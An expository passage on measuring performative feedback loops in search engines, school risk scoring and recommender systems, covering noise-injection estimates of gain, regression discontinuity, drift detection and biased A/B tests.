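Short experiments may miss gradual changes in user behavior. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next, which is plausible for occasional, unnoticed swaps. If a search engine made its results worse permanently, users might learn to scroll further down, or leave. The immediate effect on clicks could then be larger or smaller than the eventual one. Strong interventions are also hard to sustain. A Bing experiment cited in the Google case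 had to stop after a week because users noticed the drop in quality.

Opinions may change even more slowly. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, suggests that political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. A short study can also fall in an unusual period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed in different months and finds that it increases engagement in about a third of them. An experiment confined to one month could therefore get the direction of the effect over the whole year wrong.

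Longer experiments don't always find larger effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment on X found an effect of 2.1 points after ten days, though with a different intervention. Time spent on the platforms changed by less than half a minute a day, falling on Facebook and Reddit and rising on X.

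Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough to capture the settled effect on individuals, citing industry experience that users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The experiment could not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Politicians and journalists might then write different posts, and users who had become less hostile might share less hostile content. The researchers expect both changes to strengthen the effect. Extending the experiment to two years with the same participants would not have revealed these changes, because they depend on how other people respond.

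Running an experiment for longer also changes what it measures. With a gain of 0.5, the measured effect of a constant push nearly doubles within five rounds, but it can also double without feedback if people change their habits slowly. To separate feedback from slow habit change, an experimenter needs a comparison group that sees the same changes but whose responses never reach the model.

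## Measuring gain by adding noise to live predictions

Keeping one group's responses away from a model is often impractical because other software already depends on its predictions. Wager and colleagues developed a way to measure feedback while the model stays on for everyone. They were working on a problem faced by a search engine's advertising team, whose classifier scored pairs of queries and advertisements for "shoppiness". Other teams wanted to use the scores to decide how to display advertisements. Adding seller ratings to shoppy advertisements, for example, could attract clicks and so raise their scores further, as featuring did with the news classifier. Human raters had labelled examples only once, before training, so the team would not have noticed the problem as a drop in accuracy. Wager and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that worry about such feedback had delayed some collaborations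 between teams.

To test for feedback by switching off the rules that the scores trigger and seeing what changes, the team would need to know every route by which the scores could feed back into the model. It could miss a loop that runs through a system nobody thought to check.

### Feedback as a difference between two predictions

Let ŷ(t) be the model's prediction for one case in round t. Write ŷ(t+1)[y] for the prediction the model would make in the next round if the engine published y now, and ŷ(t+1)[∅] for the one it would make if the engine had never published anything. The definition of feedback from the first section then becomes

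feedback = ŷ(t+1)[ŷ(t)] − ŷ(t+1)[∅]

The two terms on the right are what statisticians call potential outcomes, the results the same case would have under different treatments. Only one of these results ever occurs. Wager and colleagues spent months on alternative definitions that led to hopeless estimation problems, even though this one looks obvious.

To make the difference measurable, they assume that feedback is additive:

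ŷ(t+1)[y] = ŷ(t+1)[∅] + f(y)

Here f is the feedback function. In a linear loop f(y) = g·y, so its slope is the gain.

Wager and colleagues publish ŷ(t) + ν, where ν is a small random number drawn separately for each case. Another option is to withhold predictions for some cases, but it may be unclear what the surrounding software should do without them. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) points out that the engine must keep the raw prediction secret. If another team could read it, that team's reaction would not depend on ν, and the estimate would miss that part of the feedback.

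### Why the slope is the gain

With noise added, the next prediction in a linear loop is

ŷ(t+1) = ŷ(t+1)[∅] + g·ŷ(t) + g·ν

Only the last term contains ν. Because ν comes from a random number generator, it is unrelated to the other two terms. The least-squares slope of ŷ(t+1) on ν is their covariance divided by the variance of ν. The first two terms contribute to the covariance only by chance, so the slope is g·Var(ν)/Var(ν) = g.

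The simplest noise is a coin flip that adds or subtracts 0.1. Suppose that in the next round the pages that got +0.1 have an average score of −1.97, and those that got −0.1 have an average of −2.03. A difference of 0.2 in the published scores has produced a difference of 0.06 in the next ones, so the estimate of g is 0.3. If an election now raises every score by 0.5, the averages become −1.47 and −1.53 and the estimate is still 0.3. An election or trend that affects only some pages can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the coin flips spread those pages about evenly over the two groups.

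Regressing the next prediction on the current prediction, instead of on the noise, can indicate strong feedback when there is none. Suppose there is no feedback. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 across all pages in every round, but next-round scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5 among pages with the same current score, because most pages stay about equally newsy. The slope on the current score is then about 0.94, which could be mistaken for a feedback loop close to runaway, while the slope on the noise is zero, apart from chance.

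### How many cases the estimate needs

For n independent cases, the standard error of the estimated gain is

SE = s / (σ·√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and s is the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation in the next predictions that the regression leaves unexplained.

If the regression uses only the noise, s is nearly the whole spread of the next predictions, or 1.5 in the example above. Most of that spread is predictable, since a page with a high score now will probably have a high score next time. Wager and colleagues therefore estimate the average next prediction for each value of the current one, subtract it from the actual next prediction, and regress the remainder on the noise. In the example, this reduces s from 1.5 to 0.5, so the same precision requires a ninth as many cases. The subtraction doesn't bias the estimate, because the noise is unrelated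 to the raw current prediction. Subtracting the effect of something recorded after publication, such as clicks, could remove the feedback the experiment is meant to detect.

With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the standard error is 0.5/(0.1 × √50,000), or about 0.022. Distinguishing a gain of 0.9 from a gain of 1 at two standard errors requires a standard error of at most 0.05, and therefore at least (0.5/(0.1 × 0.05))² = 10,000 cases.

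| Difference in g to detect at two standard errors | Cases needed with noise of 0.1 | Cases needed with noise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 160,000 |

These are minimum numbers. If the true gain is 0.9 and the experiment has 10,000 cases, the estimate falls at least two standard errors below 1 only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 20,000 cases.

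Doubling the noise cuts the number of cases needed to a quarter, but it also makes the published predictions worse. Wager and colleagues suggest using noise that is always plus or minus the same amount, as in the coin-flip example, if the damage depends mainly on the largest error. They used Gaussian noise in their experiments.

Chamandy and colleagues explored this trade-off in a simulation with 100,000 cases, 52 weekly rounds and a gain of 0.3. Every week they used the new estimate to remove feedback from the predictions. With noise of 0.1, the corrected predictions were at first about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and they improved unevenly. Noise of 0.7 worked well. With noise of 1.3, the early predictions were poor, and the extra noise did not make the later ones much more stable. The other random influences on the scores had standard deviations of about 1, so noise of 0.7 was a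 large disturbance. An operator who only wants to know the gain can use less noise and wait for more cases.

### Curves and jumps

Many systems react to a score only when it crosses a threshold, so a straight line may describe the feedback badly. Suppose that a search engine features every page with a published score above 0, and that being featured adds 0.4 to the page's next score. A coin flip adds or subtracts 0.1 as before. A page with a raw score of −0.05 is published at either 0.05 or −0.15, and its next score is 0.4 higher in the first case. A page with a raw score of −1 stays below the threshold either way, so the noise doesn't affect its next score. If 5% of pages are within 0.1 of the threshold, a linear regression gives an average gain of 0.1, even though the local slope is 2 for those pages and 0 for the rest.

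To recover the whole curve, Wager and colleagues fit f in three steps:

1. Publish the noisy predictions, and record each raw prediction, its noise and the next prediction.
2. Estimate the average next prediction for each value of the raw current prediction. This average includes any trend, plus the feedback averaged over the possible noise values.
3. Subtract the average from each next prediction. What remains is f(ŷ + ν) minus the average of f over the noise, plus random error. Find the curve f that best fits these differences.

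In the threshold example, the page at −0.05 has an average feedback of 0.2, so step 3 leaves +0.2 when the noise is positive and −0.2 when it is negative. Each case gives information about f only over the narrow range that its noise can reach. Cases with different scores cover different ranges, and the fit joins them into a single curve.

Wager and colleagues build f from a spline, a smooth curve made of several polynomial pieces, plus a jump at a location they choose in advance. Step 3 is then an ordinary linear regression. They told the reviewers that this simplicity helped win over managers, who feared large financial losses from untested algorithms on live servers. Having to choose the jump's location is a weakness, because a smooth spline would blur a threshold that nobody knew about.

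In simulations with 100,000 cases, a natural spread of 0.5 and noise of 0.25, the method recovered six different feedback functions, including one that was zero everywhere. It was less precise at high predicted probabilities, where there were fewer cases.

### The pilot on search-engine logs

The pilot used historical logs and a logistic regression classifier from a working search engine. The engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and worried this could create harmful feedback loops. Wager and colleagues used half of about 100,000 cases to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate feedback over five periods.

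In each period, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predictions' log-odds. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), so adding 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5% and one of 5% to about 5.5%.

Wager and colleagues added the feedback themselves, using half a dozen rules. Each rule raised a certain feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was high and the published prediction was above even odds. Because they knew what the predictions would have been without the rules, they could compare their estimate with the true curve. The estimate had about the right shape, including a jump at even odds, though the fit was imperfect. The test was demanding because the rules violated the additivity assumption by depending on the features as well as the prediction.

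The pilot therefore showed that the method can detect realistic feedback in real data, but not how much feedback the live search engine had. Users never saw the noisy predictions, so they could not react to them. Wager and colleagues remark that the average feedback was well within the classifier's noise level and might not be a concern yet, but they are describing the feedback they had inserted.

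A reviewer objected that the paper gives the size of the added noise but not of the natural noise. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 0.1 was a small or large disturbance, or calculate the precision they should expect. Wager and colleagues replied that the company had refused to let them describe the pilot in more detail because spammers could have exploited information about the classifier.

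### Where the slope and the gain come apart

Additivity means that a change in the published score has the same effect whatever the model would have predicted without feedback. One reviewer suggested treating additivity as a first-order approximation, which is reasonable for small noise. If additivity fails, randomisation still gives a valid average effect, but the average can hide a dangerous loop. For example, if half of all pages have a gain of 0 and the other half a gain of 1.2, the regression gives 0.6. That suggests a stable loop with a total amplification of 2.5, even though feedback on half the pages grows with each cycle. Wager and colleagues propose letting f depend on other variables, such as geographic region, which would reveal the problem if one of those variables separated the two kinds of page.

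Additivity matters even more for the full curve. Noise of 0.1 never moves a page from a score of −3 to a score of 1, so the estimate of f at 1 comes entirely from pages that already had scores near 1. Pages with low scores might respond differently if the engine gave them high ones. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) similarly argues that noise with a limited range identifies the effect of predictions on outcomes only close to the predictions the deployed model already makes.

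The method also can't determine the intercept of f. Every observation is a difference between values of f, so adding a constant to the whole curve would leave the data unchanged. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, a choice they call rather arbitrary. If displaying any score at all, high or low, raised every page's next score by 0.2, the method would not detect it. The gain would still be correct, because a constant doesn't change the slope. But without the constant, the method can't show how far the whole system has moved since deployment.

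To find the constant, an operator needs some cases without predictions. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out groups in medicine, whose members get standard care whatever the model predicts. They note that such groups are hard to arrange for models that predict hospital readmission or death. If the operator estimates the slope from noisy predictions for everyone else, the hold-out group can be small, because it is needed only to estimate the average level.

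Delayed effects can make a loop look weaker than it is. Suppose that raising a published prediction by one unit raises the next prediction by 0.3 and directly adds another 0.2 to the one after that. The regression gives a gain of 0.3 and a total amplification of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, but the true total amplification is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Wager and colleagues say that the timing of the records doesn't matter as long as each one contains a previous prediction, its noise and the current prediction. Different cases can therefore have rounds at different times, but the regression still misses direct effects that take more than one round to appear.

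Regressing each prediction on the noise from several earlier rounds would help detect delayed effects. In this example, the slope on the noise from two rounds back is 0.29, of which 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) comes through the prediction in between and 0.2 is the delayed effect. Alternatively, keeping each case's noise fixed until the scores settle would measure the total amplification directly, whatever the delays. In this example, the published score would end up 2 units higher for every unit of noise.

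Effects can also spill over from one case to another. Suppose two pages compete for one featured position. Raising one page's published score by a unit raises its own next score by 0.3 and lowers its rival's by 0.3. The regression gives a gain of 0.3. But if a news event raises both scores equally, neither page gets an advantage, so the gain for this shared push is zero. Giving competing pages the same noise would measure their response to a shared push, but it can make the estimate much less precise if the pages in a group also share other random influences.

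In *Causality in machine learning*, Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues (2017) describe a related difficulty with news recommendations. Adding noise to the scores of some stories may change the recommender's decisions about others, and the effect of each change is hard to isolate. An odd recommendation might also lead readers to ignore the rest of the list. At Google they often randomised the decisions directly, because the results were easier to interpret, and then checked those results against more realistic randomisation. The two approaches agreed well.

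### Loops through retraining

Wager and colleagues treat the model as fixed, so their method measures serving loops and can miss a retraining loop completely. In the Gaussian example from the section on sensitivity, the model is a single number θ and the data have a mean of 1 + 0.5·θ, so the gain is 0.5. If each person receives θ plus individual noise, and the developer then retrains the model on everyone's data, the noise averages out and the new model gives everyone the same raw prediction. That prediction can't be correlated with the noise each person received, so the estimated gain is zero.

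The developer could still use the same noise to measure the first link in the loop, the effect of predictions on outcomes, if it recorded both. People whose predictions were raised by 0.1 would have outcomes 0.05 higher on average. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang stress that this effect can't be measured from sequences of predictions alone. To calculate the gain, the developer would then have to work out how the outcomes change the next model.

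A more direct approach is to vary the model and keep the data from each version separate. For example, one group gets θ = 1.9 and another gets θ = 2.1. If the developer retrains a separate model for each group, the new values will be about 1.95 and 2.05. The difference has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1, so the estimated gain is 0.5. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each group needs about 20,000 people for the estimated gain to have a standard error of 0.05. The groups must also not influence each other, which is hard to guarantee on a social network.

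Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, also perturb the deployed model's parameters. They use the resulting data to estimate how the probability of each observation changes with the parameters, without modeling the whole distribution map. They do this to calculate confidence regions for models after repeated retraining, but the estimates also describe how strongly the data respond to the model. They tested their methods on synthetic data, on simulated feedback in an educational setting, and on a router that chooses which language-model responses to sample and then learns from them.

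### Use outside simulations

Published measurements of a live system's gain with this method are hard to find. Chamandy and colleagues returned to the method a year after the conference paper, but only in simulation. Muralidharan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original method, report that Google used randomised data to solve some long-standing prediction problems, but they don't report a gain.

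Later research has mostly tested whether feedback exists, without measuring its strength. The detector by Gower-Winter and colleagues divides cases into blocks by the value of one feature and assigns opposite predictions to neighbouring blocks. It swaps the predictions at regular intervals and checks whether the mix of incoming cases shifts in response. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it only on data with invented feedback, because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback.

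Their detector depends on change, so it can fail once a loop has settled. In one simulation, the detector found the feedback in every run when it handled all the cases. The detection rate fell to 58% when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. The classifier had already pushed the data close to a stable state, which left little further change to detect. Adding noise to predictions avoids this problem because each random number creates a new small disturbance, even after the loop has settled.

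Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, run the test before deployment. While collecting training data, they assign each case a yes or no prediction at random and compare the two groups' outcomes. By their formula, detecting a change in the outcome's probability from 50% to 60% takes at least 190 cases per group, while a change from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. The test detects only the effect of predictions on outcomes, and it requires completely random predictions instead of slightly noisy ones.

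The need to add noise is a serious obstacle wherever predictions decide how people are treated. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which the rules for lenders don't currently allow. Small noise is less drastic, but it could still lead a lender to reject an applicant close to the cut-off. For search results and advertisements, where a small error does little harm, the shortage of published measurements may have more to do with secrecy, since a company that measured its own gain would have little reason to publish it.

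## Estimating feedback from logs without an experiment

Adding noise to predictions requires control over a live system, and many investigators have only its logs. Suppose a property website estimates every house's sale price at $3,000 per square metre, and houses sell for that much on average. Buyers may ignore the estimates and value floor space at $3,000 per square metre. Or they may value it at $1,500 and add half of the published estimate to what they pay, which produces the same average price (1,500 + 0.5 × 3,000 = 3,000). If the site retrains on sale prices, the gain is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

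The logs look the same in both cases, even after a million sales, because two houses of the same size never get different estimates. The difference would appear only if the site changed its formula. If it raised its estimates to $3,600, prices would stay at $3,000 in the first case and rise to $3,300 in the second.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that whenever a prediction is a fixed function of the features, you can't use the logs to separate its effect on the outcome from the effect of the features without further assumptions. The data lack overlap, the condition that each kind of case has some chance of getting each prediction.

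### Predicting from predictions

The "predicting from predictions" method is to record every prediction and then train a second model to forecast outcomes from both the features and the prediction. Varying the prediction in the second model while holding the features fixed gives the prediction's effect on the outcome, provided that something in the data distinguishes this effect from that of the features.

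Without such a separation, the method can greatly overestimate the effect of the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested it on 200,000 census income records with simulated effects. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the second model fitted the whole outcome as an effect of the predictions, so its estimate of a true effect α was 1 + α. For a true effect of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.5, which suggests a runaway loop. When the researchers switched to a new predictor, the second model also made larger errors than a model that left the predictions out.

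Randomness in the predictions solves the problem, whether the noise is added for this purpose or is already there for another, such as privacy. In the simulations, even a little noise was enough. Variation that isn't random can mislead, though. If the website's staff raise the estimate for a house because it has a sea view, and the records don't mention the view, the house gets a higher estimate than another of the same size, but it would have sold for more anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe the same problem with expert predictions, where outcomes may differ after a "yes" and a "no" only because the expert can tell the cases apart.

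Discrete predictions can also make it possible to estimate feedback from logs. Suppose the site shows no estimates, only a "premium" badge on houses it values above $500,000. The value of a house should rise smoothly with its size, so if sale prices jump by $8,000 at the cut-off, the badge is the likely cause. This inference fails if a property tax starts at the same value, or if sellers exaggerate their floor area to get the badge. The jump also measures the badge's effect only for houses valued near $500,000. Applying it to a much larger house requires assuming that the badge adds the same amount to every house's price.

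The third possibility is to assume that the features' direct effect has a restricted shape. For example, the site's estimate might be 2x + x² while sale prices follow 2x + 0.5x², where x is floor area in hundreds of square metres and prices are in units of $100,000. If the direct effect of floor area on prices is linear, the x² term in sale prices must come from the estimates. Its coefficient is half the one in the estimates, so the effect of the estimates is 0.5. But if buyers pay a premium for very large houses, the same term could arise without feedback. This condition seems the hardest to rely on, because investigators rarely know the shape of the direct effect.

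All three approaches assume that predictions change outcomes but not features, and that the prediction for one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that car navigation violates the second assumption, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. House price prediction may violate it too, if buyers look at the estimates for neighbouring houses.

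### Cut-offs, updates and outages

A natural experiment is an event that changes predictions for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, without any action by the investigator. The badge's cut-off is one example, because houses just above and below it are nearly identical.

A model update can also serve as a natural experiment. Suppose an update raises the estimates for houses with gardens by $10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. If houses with gardens then sell for $4,000 more relative to other houses, the estimated effect is 0.4. But developers often update a model because the world has changed. If gardens had become fashionable, the new estimates would follow a trend that was raising prices anyway, and the 0.4 would include the effect of that trend. An update that fixes a software bug makes a more convincing natural experiment than one that retrains the model on recent sales.

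Nobody sees new predictions during an outage, so comparing outcomes then with outcomes at other times could show the effect of having predictions at all. Adding small noise to predictions can't reveal this effect. However, outages are usually short, and buyers may remember the estimates they saw the day before. If heavy traffic causes the outage, it also coincides with unusual demand, which could itself affect outcomes.

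### Wisconsin's risk labels

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied a cut-off in Wisconsin's early-warning system for schools, which had a small effect on graduation, as the first section mentioned. The system estimated each student's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.03. It labelled students high-risk if the top of this range was below 0.785, low-risk if the bottom was above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first.

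The researchers compared students whose range ended within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits a separate line on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the lines at that point. Scores did not bunch on either side, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

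| Change of label | Effect on on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

Both intervals include zero. Doubling the width of the band around the cut-off halved the estimated effect of the high-risk label to 2.4 points. Among girls, the estimate was about zero, though with a very wide interval. The design also needs about four times as many students as a randomised comparison to reach the same precision, because fitting two sloping lines roughly doubles the standard error for a given number of students.

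These estimates allow a rough calculation of the gain. Among the roughly 215,000 students with both an eighth-grade score and a known outcome, lowering every score by one percentage point would move about 0.44% from moderate to high risk and 0.64% from low to moderate, judging by the number of students near the cut-offs. The statewide graduation rate would then rise by about 0.035 percentage points. If the next model's scores rose by the same amount, the gain would be about −0.035. The ends of both intervals give a range from about −0.1 to 0.03. The calculation suggests that the loop was weak, although it assumes that schools respond to the labels and not to the exact scores.

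The feedback was also slow. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade no later than 2015–16, so a round took at least five years, and the system's eleven years allowed about two rounds. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state also kept no systematic record of what schools did in response to the scores. The data therefore can't show whether schools did little or tried things that didn't work.

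The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, as one would expect if warnings had prevented some from dropping out. But among white students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted probability of graduating was around 35%. This 45-point gap is more than nine times the estimated effect of a high-risk label, so feedback is unlikely to explain most of it.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions. The state trained new models every year, so similar students could get somewhat different scores in different years. A model that used both these scores and the students' features predicted graduation no better than one that used only the features, and both had a mean squared error of 0.052. The scores may have had no effect, but the researchers warn that the scores may also have varied too little from year to year for the test to work.

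### Using shocks to what people watch

On a platform that reacts to its users every day, investigators can look for variation in behaviour instead of in predictions. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, model what a person watches and what the platform recommends as a sequence:

x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + h(u(t−1)) + outside shock

u(t) = k(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

Here x is viewing and u is the platform's recommendations. The investigator wants to know the function h, which is the effect of recommendations on viewing. The functions k and r describe how recommendations depend on recent viewing and on previous recommendations.

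Suppose two people each watch three hours of cooking videos this week, but last week one of them watched six hours because of a televised contest. The platform changes its recommendations gradually, so it still recommends more cooking videos to that person than to the other. If that person also watches more next week, the extra recommendations are the likely cause.

Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive rounds are enough to determine the effect if the shocks can push viewing to any level and the platform responds to them. The result holds even if the platform's rule is deterministic. The proof also requires that only the most recent round directly affects the next one. In the example, if six hours of cooking videos created a lasting habit, the method would wrongly count the habit as an effect of the recommendations.

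The approach was tested on a simulated recommender with 2,000 users and four topics, where users gave higher ratings to topics they had seen recently. For one user and one topic, the estimated average rating was 4.74, and the true value was 4.76. The estimate was close even though the simulated users remembered their last three recommendations, which broke the model's assumption about memory.

Adjusting for a longer history would reduce the risk from habits, but it makes comparable cases harder to find. The paper's earlier version (2023) shows this with American data on avocado prices and sales, treating the price as the platform's action. The researchers sorted past sales into "high" and "low". When they adjusted for three past periods, every sales history was followed by both high and low prices somewhere in the data, but with nine periods, 73 of the 145 histories were never followed by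 a high price. An estimator that fills such gaps with an overall average still produces an estimate, but it can be badly wrong. In the recommender simulation, it underestimated the effect.

An estimate of h covers only the first link of the feedback loop. If the logs include both viewing and recommendations, they may also show how strongly viewing changes later recommendations.

### Detecting drift that a model causes

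Ordinary drift detectors look for changes in a data stream, whatever the cause. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, notes that most definitions of drift don't specify which part of the data-generating process has changed. In simulations, changes with different causes left different patterns in the data. Such patterns may help narrow down the cause, but growing public interest in gardens and a website that promotes gardens could leave the same pattern.

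Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two standard detectors on data with simulated feedback. ADWIN, which monitors the features, detected all but the weakest feedback when the deployed classifier was causing drift. DDM, which monitors the classifier's errors, detected none, because the feedback did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Their own method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, is the detector with alternating blocks from the previous section. Outside drift is unlikely to match its regular pattern, but it needs more than existing logs, since some cases must get deliberately wrong predictions. With two classes, 0 and 1, it works as follows:

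1. Divide the range of one feature into blocks, and predict 1 and 0 in alternating blocks, ignoring what a trained model would say.
2. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 by default, swap the predictions. Repeat this until the stream ends.
3. Within each period, take the first 100 and last 100 cases. For each class, calculate how much the share of correct predictions has changed between them.
4. Test whether these changes lean consistently in one direction. If predicting 1 attracts more cases that really are 1s, the share of correct predictions will tend to rise within each period, whichever blocks currently get that prediction.

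The main tests used 100,000 cases per run. Longer periods generally made feedback easier to detect, because it had more time to build up. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual outside drift also did little harm in the tests, but the researchers note that a cluster of cases moving from one block to the next within a period could cause a false alarm or hide real feedback.

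When there was no feedback, the method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, although its significance threshold was 1%. One reason may be that the published pseudocode compares the list of changes with a sign-reversed copy of itself, using a test meant for two independent samples. This alone would raise the false-alarm rate to about 7% for each class.

The researchers added feedback to real datasets about drinking water and loans, and the method detected nearly all but the weakest effects. It detected nothing in a credit-card dataset where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, so a window of 100 cases would usually contain no fraud.

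Detecting feedback does not measure its gain. The test becomes more sensitive with more data, so a weak effect can produce a small p-value in a long stream. The test covers only the link from predictions to incoming cases, and it can miss immediate effects. If a prediction immediately changes the outcome of the same case, the first and last 100 cases in a period are equally affected, so the difference between them is zero.

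Failing to detect feedback is weak evidence that there is none. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect reliably with the available number of cases. With 1,000 cases per group and a baseline probability of 50%, their formula from the previous section gives a limit of about 4.4 percentage points.

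## Measuring loops in recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems can experiment on their own users instead of relying on logs. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets a new algorithm (the treatment), the rest keep the old one (the control), and the company compares the two groups. This measures a change's immediate effect on users well, but it can miss the later effects of a feedback loop because both algorithms usually learn from the same pool of data.

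### Why an ordinary A/B test misjudges a loop

Suppose a video platform tests an algorithm that recommends more new videos. Users who get the new algorithm discover a good cooking series, and their viewing data is used to train both algorithms. The old algorithm then starts recommending the series to the control group, so the difference between the groups shrinks, even though the new algorithm caused the improvement in both. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In their view, a test should include each algorithm's feedback loop with its own data and suppress feedback from the other algorithm's data.

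In a linear loop, the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the new algorithm adds 1 to the output for treated users in every round, and half of all users get it. Everyone's next output also rises by 0.5 times the average output across the platform, so the gain is g = 0.5. Output settles at 1.5 for treated users and 0.5 for control users, a difference of 1. If everyone had the new algorithm, output would settle at 2. The test measures only the direct effect of the algorithm, because the loop adds the same amount to both groups and cancels out. Running the test for longer or treating more users doesn't remove the error. With a gain of −0.5, the measured difference would still be 1, although a full launch would raise output by only 2/3.

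Pooled data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) considers a platform that recommends one of several cleaning companies to each user and learns from the ratings. A greedy algorithm always picks the company with the highest average rating so far. If the best company gets a poor first rating, the algorithm may never try it again, so its expected shortfall compared with always picking the best company grows in proportion to the number of users. The shortfall of a well-tuned algorithm that sometimes tries other companies grows only logarithmically.

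When the two algorithms share ratings in an A/B test, the greedy one benefits from the other's exploration without exploring itself. Li and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall then stays below a constant however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's shortfall keeps growing as it experiments. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do worse alone. When the worse algorithm is instead one that explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly in the cases they analyse. To detect a reversal, they suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If the average result across the whole platform gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

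### Keeping the data apart

Brennan and colleagues model each user's outcome as the algorithm's direct effect plus the benefit of what it learns from other users. Suppose a new algorithm explores more, which directly lowers each treated user's engagement by half a point. Learning from other users' data raises engagement by 3 points if all of them are treated, but by only 1 point if all are controls, because control data contain less exploration. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would therefore raise engagement by 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. In an ordinary test with an even split, both algorithms learn from the same mixture of data, so the test shows a difference of −0.5 points and the company rejects the better algorithm.

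Several designs reduce this error by keeping the data apart.

| Design | What it separates | Estimate in the example (truth: 1.5) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Nothing | −0.5 | Symbiosis bias |
| Cluster-randomised | Groups of similar users, such as countries | 1.0, if a quarter of the learning crosses between groups | Less precise results |
| Data-diverted | Training data | 0.5 | Each algorithm has half the data |
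| User-corpus co-diverted | Users and items together | 0.5, if a smaller catalogue hurts both algorithms equally | Half the data and half the catalogue |
| Query-randomised | Search phrases | 1.5, if all learning stays within a phrase | Misses effects on a user's other searches |

The two estimates of 0.5 assume that the benefit of data is proportional to the amount, so halving the data halves the better-informed algorithm's advantage. With diminishing returns, the error would be smaller. Data diversion distorts the comparison more when the groups are unequal, because an algorithm trained on 5% of the users' data is compared with one trained on the other 95%. A company can instead compare the 5% with a control group of the same size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. It would still have to train and store a second version of each model, which Li and colleagues consider impractical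 for companies that run many tests at once.

Co-diversion can also measure effects on items. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) counts how many new items reach a certain number of positive interactions within a set time. A split by users alone can't measure this, because an item that finds an audience in one group can appear in the other. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes giving 5% of users access to 5% of the catalogue, to keep the same proportions as in a full launch. The result still depends on the small catalogue behaving like a scaled-down version of the full one.

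Brennan and colleagues compared the first four designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten items released in each of 100 rounds. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations. In the main comparison, all three alternatives reduced the error in the estimated treatment effect. Co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but clustering did not deprive either algorithm of data.

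*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) corrects for the mixture without splitting the data. It trains a model to predict the probability that each record came from a given group, then uses these predictions to weight the records when training the two algorithms. Brennan and colleagues object that such probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. Another option is to alternate the algorithms over time for all users, but then a purchase made under one algorithm may result from a recommendation by the other.

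### What the gap between two tests measures

In the linear example, a pooled test reports the first effect of the push, 1, and a perfectly separated test reports the eventual effect, 2. Dividing the second by the first gives the total amplification, and therefore

g = 1 − (pooled effect / separated effect)

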